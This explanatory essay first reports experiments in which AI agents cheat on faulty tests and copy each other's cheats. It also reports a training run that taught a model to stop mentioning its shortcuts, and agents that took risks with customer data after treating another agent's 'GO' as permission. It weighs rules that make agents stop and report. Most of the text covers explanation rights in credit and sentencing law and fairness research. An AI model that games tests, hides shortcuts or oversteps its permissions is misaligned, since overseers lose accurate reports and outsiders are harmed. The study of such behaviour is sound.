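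A check that rejects nearly every cheat does not necessarily stop other agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would prevent this.

Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had not been labelled in the record, compared with 82% if it had already been labelled as accepted.

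The habit of cheating could also carry over to a new problem. Agents cheated 70% of the time when they had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% of the time when they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with labels, because some problems may lead agents throughout a network to cheat, whether or not they copy each other. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem in these networks. Most of the experiments used a single model and started with a cheat that Vaid had planted, so they are better evidence of how cheating can spread than of how often it would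 start in ordinary use.

### Should an agent fail instead of working around a limit?

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct would require the company's models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. OpenAI is similarly rewarding models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

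An agent that obeys a rule against cheating may leave more work unfinished, but ordinary scores exaggerate the difference. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks are impossible. One agent does the other 80 properly and cheats on those 20, so it passes all 100. A second agent follows the rule. It finishes 76 tasks, correctly reports that 20 are impossible and gives up on four it could have done. Its score is 24 points lower, but it has properly done only four fewer tasks.

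The rule also makes problems easier to fix, because when an agent stops and reports a faulty test instead of cheating, people learn of the fault and can correct it. It also protects people outside the task, such as Hugging Face's customers, who had no say in whether the agents should take risks with their data. Letting agents decide when a limit matters is a poor alternative if they can mistake another agent's "GO" for permission.

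The strongest objection to the rule is that some limits are badly drawn. An agent may lack access to a file only because someone forgot to grant it, and stopping could needlessly delay urgent work. Asking for permission solves this if somebody is available to answer. Stopping can also do damage, for example when an agent is halfway through moving a database, so a sensible rule has to let the agent reach a safe state first.

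It can also be hard to tell a limit from an ordinary obstacle. Most programmers would want an agent to switch to another software library if one is broken, but not to bypass a password. The rule should therefore apply to what an agent has permission to do, and leave it free to find unfamiliar methods within those bounds, such as AlphaGo's surprising but legal move 37.

Writing the rule down is not enough to make agents follow it. ExploitGym's instructions already ruled out other routes to the flag, and Vaid's agents had permission to give up. Developers have to train for the behaviour and check for it in what agents do, because grading what a model writes can teach it to stop mentioning its shortcuts, as happened in the training run described in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon.

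Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments shows that a capable model can follow such a rule even when its teammates don't. But all 84 cases involved a faulty test, so they don't show how often the rule would lead the model to give up on a task that was hard but possible. To find out, evaluators would need to mix impossible tasks with difficult but solvable ones and count how many of each an agent abandons.

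## Decisions about people and the right to reasons

An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers harms people outside its task. In decisions about credit, jobs or prison, the method can wrong the person being judged, even if the result is accurate. European law therefore gives people some right to know how a system judged them. A leading American case, however, allowed a court to use a score that nobody in the courtroom could explain.

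### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a right people have under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when decisions are automated. Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

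In 2019 an Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet. The company had sent CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data had counted equally towards it, but this did not explain how it had reached the score. The information also suggested that her credit was very good, although the phone company had refused her a contract because it was supposedly bad. The explanation apparently did not faithfully describe the check that led to the refusal.

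The company disclosed nothing more, and a court in Vienna had to decide what it must disclose. A court-appointed expert recommended disclosing CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much of this the GDPR required.

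The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and clear enough for them to understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. But a company can't refuse to explain a system on the grounds that it is complicated. The judges suggested that a company might meet the requirement by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

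Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 80 points, subtracts 15 for each missed payment and 10 for a recent move, and requires 60. An applicant with one missed payment and a recent move scores 55. She would have passed with 65 if she had not moved, or with 70 if she had not missed the payment. If the lender mentioned only the move, she would not learn about the missed payment, which might be on someone else's debt recorded under her name. This kind of explanation is therefore useful only if it covers all the data that mattered. The GDPR separately entitles her to see her data and check that they are correct.

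The CJEU ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that this conflicts with the GDPR, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

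The phone company, not Dun & Bradstreet, had refused the contract. But the law firm Arthur Cox points to an earlier CJEU ruling, on the credit agency SCHUFA, that treats a score as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Without that rule, Dun & Bradstreet might have argued that the decision belonged to the phone company, and the phone company could have replied that it had seen only a number.

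### A secret score at a sentencing hearing

Eric Loomis had less success challenging a secret score in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal file and an interview. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales, which cover risk before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

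The judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. The sentences included six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the scores because the method was secret, that they described groups and not him as an individual, and that they took account of his gender.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected all three arguments. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not disclose how the program weighed its factors. But Loomis had seen the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his past, including 12 arrests. The justices reasoned that he could correct any wrong answers and argue that other facts made the scores misleading.

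This protected Loomis against errors in the data but not in how the program weighted it. If the program counted 12 arrests far too heavily, confirming the number would not help him. A defence expert testified that the sentencing judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The justices allowed judges to consider the scores but limited their use. A judge may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing the scores must include a warning that the method is secret, that it identifies high-risk groups and not particular high-risk people, and that some studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minorities. At the time, nobody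 had completed a study validating the program on Wisconsin's population.

A judge who reads a warning knows to be careful with the score, but not how far to adjust it or in which direction. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers. The court had also refused, over her objection, to accept a brief from Northpointe. Abrahamson noted a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that result is right, the secret method may not even have been more accurate than a simple one.

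Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the decision failed to protect defendants' due process rights. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The right CK relied on covers decisions that are automated, or that depend so heavily on a score that the law treats them as automated. In many other decisions, as in Loomis's case, a person makes the final choice after seeing a system's output. The EU AI Act's *Article 86* lets people affected by such decisions ask the organisation that used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

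The right applies only if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes employment, education and access to essential services. Article 86 excludes the part of the list on critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Where other EU law already provides the same right, that law takes priority.

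It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions listed in the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for the listed systems, including the rule that classifies them as high-risk, until 2 December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives both dates. A rejected job applicant could argue that the right already applies because the list exists. The employer could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rule takes effect.

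Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that systems lawfully on the market before the new date will not have to meet the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. The exemption is worded broadly enough that it could also exempt these systems from Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### Two lenders that decide every case alike

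These laws assume that an accurate result is not always enough. Three main arguments support this assumption: people need reasons to contest a decision, some grounds are forbidden however well they predict, and a fair procedure has value in itself. One way to test these arguments is to imagine two systems with identical results.

Suppose two lenders, Ledger and Origin, assess the same 1,000 people. Ledger refuses anyone who has missed two or more payments. Origin refuses anyone from one ethnic group. By coincidence, the 200 people Ledger refuses are exactly the members of that group. Both lenders therefore refuse the same people and have the same losses, so comparing their decisions would not show that they use different rules.

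The CJEU's main argument for explanations is that people need them to contest decisions. People who don't know why a system refused them can't respond properly. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued more broadly in 2022 that people need explanations to challenge mistakes and to plan how to do better under the rules.

Suppose one of the 200 discovers that her missed payments belong to a stranger with the same name. Once she corrects the record, Ledger approves her but Origin still refuses her. The lenders made the same decision in every actual case, but they would decide some possible cases differently. Much of this argument is therefore still about outcomes, because reasons help people find individual mistakes that a good average hides. If every record were correct and nobody's circumstances changed, Ledger's customers would have less use for reasons, though they could still fairly ask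 whether the rule was sensible. Origin's customers would need reasons more, because the reason for their refusal would give them grounds to sue.

The argument from forbidden grounds does not depend on mistakes. Origin treats people's ethnic origin as a reason to refuse them, and would do so even if they had paid every bill. That is wrong whether or not such a case ever comes up. Ledger's refusals hurt its customers just as much, as someone who cares only about results could point out, and a rule that excludes an entire ethnic group needs a good justification even if it never mentions ethnicity. But Ledger can at least try to justify its rule by pointing to something its customers did.

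The GDPR generally forbids automated decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion or health, with exceptions for explicit consent and substantial public interest but not for predictive accuracy. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, by contrast, held that using gender in Loomis's case was acceptable because it "promotes accuracy". Loomis had cited a US Supreme Court decision against an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. That court found that statistics about young men's drinking were not enough to justify treating them differently. But its decision concerned equal protection, a claim Loomis had not made.

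Because COMPAS was secret, nobody could establish how it used gender, either. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, which would have raised his score. The state said that COMPAS gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with others of the same gender. If men generally have higher raw scores, comparing Loomis only with men would have lowered his ranking. The justices approved the use of gender without knowing which account was right.

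An investigator could tell Ledger from Origin by testing them with invented applicants, such as a member of the ethnic group with a perfect record. This works less well on a learned system that never receives ethnicity but can infer it from an address. To check whether it does, the investigator needs to know the ethnicity of real applicants, which is the kind of data that lenders should not use. The European Union's July regulation therefore lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

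To test whether fair procedure matters in itself, it is more useful to compare two branches of Ledger that make the same correct decisions than to compare Ledger with Origin, since Ledger could treat its customers badly and Origin could be courteous. One branch explains each refusal and hears objections, and the other texts "no". If no objection ever succeeds, the hearings change no result, and some people would call them a waste of money. Others would say that an institution with power over people owes them an answer, just as a defendant should have a trial even if the evidence is overwhelming. Results can't settle this disagreement, though they can show how people react to the two kinds of treatment.

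### Do people care about the procedure or the result?

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker ran experiments with simulated legal disputes. Participants preferred procedures that let each side present its own evidence over ones in which an official controlled the investigation. They rated letting each side present its own evidence as fairer whether they won or lost. Thibaut and Walker thought people valued control over the evidence mainly because it helped them get a fair result.

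Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley found in 1990 that this could not be the whole explanation. They set students a target for a piece of work. Some students could give their opinion before hearing the target, some only afterwards, when it could change nothing, and some not at all. Those who spoke afterwards thought the procedure was fairer than those who never spoke did, but less fair than those who spoke beforehand did.

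Tom Tyler studied real encounters with the law by interviewing 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. Those who felt that the police or courts had treated them fairly were more likely to see the authorities as legitimate, and people who saw them as legitimate reported obeying the law more. How favourable the result was mattered less. These are correlations, however, and people who already respect the police may be more inclined to see their treatment as fair. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in a 2017 review that research had not yet shown that fair treatment causes people to obey the law.

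Experiments with AI decisions have had more mixed results. In a 2018 study, Min Kyung Lee described the same workplace decisions to different people, telling some that a manager had made them and others that an algorithm had. People thought the two were equally fair at assigning and scheduling work, but they thought the algorithm was less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. Many doubted that it could judge a person properly.

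But people also tend to call a system fair when it favours them. Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu (2020) asked online workers to rate the fairness of an algorithm that would decide whether they received a valued qualification. Their ratings rose more when the decision favoured them than they fell when the algorithm was described as heavily biased against some groups. A bank that surveyed only its successful applicants could therefore get high fairness ratings for a discriminatory system.

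None of this research can show that a procedure really is fair. The students who gave their opinion too late to affect the target still felt better about it, and a company could take advantage of this by offering appeals that never succeed. To tell whether appeals are real, an auditor would have to count how many change a decision and check whether the right ones do.

### Holding decision makers to account

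Organisations can also choose whether to judge their staff by how they decide or by the results. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under certain conditions. People should know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it. Their audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask and care about accuracy. They should not know the audience's opinion, so that they can't simply agree with it, and the audience should be more interested in how they decide than in a particular outcome.

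This conclusion rests partly on a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, in which people had already invested in a failing product. Those who expected to be judged on their decision process then put less money into it than those who expected to be judged on the result. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found in 1996 that accountability for the process also made people's confidence match their accuracy better.

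Later experiments by Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga (2011) found that accountability for the process gave better results than accountability for the outcome in simple judgements, where each piece of evidence counts separately, but not in complex ones, where the meaning of each piece depends on the others. Having to justify each step encourages people to use rules they can state, which helps less when good judgement depends on recognising similar cases.

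The strongest evidence for judging by results comes from a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, which Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2017. Forecasters accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those accountable for their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped others. Forecasters accountable for both kept some of each advantage.

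In the tournament, as in hurricane forecasting, everyone eventually found out who was right. Lenders and judges get much poorer feedback. A lender learns whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. Suppose it refuses 200 people, of whom 150 would have repaid. Its records will show none of those 150 mistakes, and its strictness may even make its loss rate look excellent. A judge who imprisons someone also can't observe what that person would have done on probation. Evaluating these decisions only by their recorded outcomes rewards caution even when it harms people who were refused loans or probation, so someone also has to examine the reasons.

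### Are human reasons any better?

Human decision makers can't fully explain themselves either. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but they said they chose on quality, and nobody mentioned position. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. People missed most of the switches and readily gave reasons for choices they had not made.

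John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argued in 2019 that demands for transparent AI often apply a double standard. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We accept a judge's or official's decision if they give reasons that make sense, without asking how their brain produced it.
2. These reasons may be incomplete, or rationalisations that the person sincerely believes.
3. It is therefore inconsistent to reject an AI system because nobody can trace its internal workings.
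4. We should ask AI systems for the same kind of explanation that we accept from people, in terms of the considerations behind the decision.

Loomis's case supports the second step. At a later hearing, the sentencing judge said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin relied on this. The judge may well have been right, but nobody could rerun the hearing without the scores to check.

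One reply to the objection is that a programmer could have run such a test on software. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues argued in 2018 that discrimination can be easier to detect in algorithms than in people, provided the law requires organisations to keep the necessary data and open them to inspection. It is reasonable to ask more of a system when the additional evidence exists and is fairly easy to get. This does not excuse human prejudice, and the same auditors could compare how officials treat similar applicants.

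Another reply is that a stated reason can be useful even if it did not cause the decision. If a judge writes that a defendant has 12 previous arrests, the defendant can show that there were only two, and a higher court can rule that arrests without convictions should not count. The judge is also under pressure to treat the next defendant with 12 arrests the same way. An AI-written reason can give applicants grounds for appeal and constrain later decisions only if the organisation using the system accepts it as binding and reconsiders the decision when the reason turns out to be false.

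Scale also matters, because a person can avoid a prejudiced loan officer by going to another bank, but one credit score may shut them out of every company that buys it. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that some situations justify demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people.

The double-standard objection is strong against anyone who wants every internal calculation explained before a lender may use a system. CK's right does not go that far, since the CJEU said that even the full formula would not be a proper explanation. It does require an account of the procedure the company actually applied, which is more than we can usually verify about a person. Dun & Bradstreet's letter shows why that account is worth asking for. The reasons it gave CK sounded plausible, but they described a customer with very good credit.
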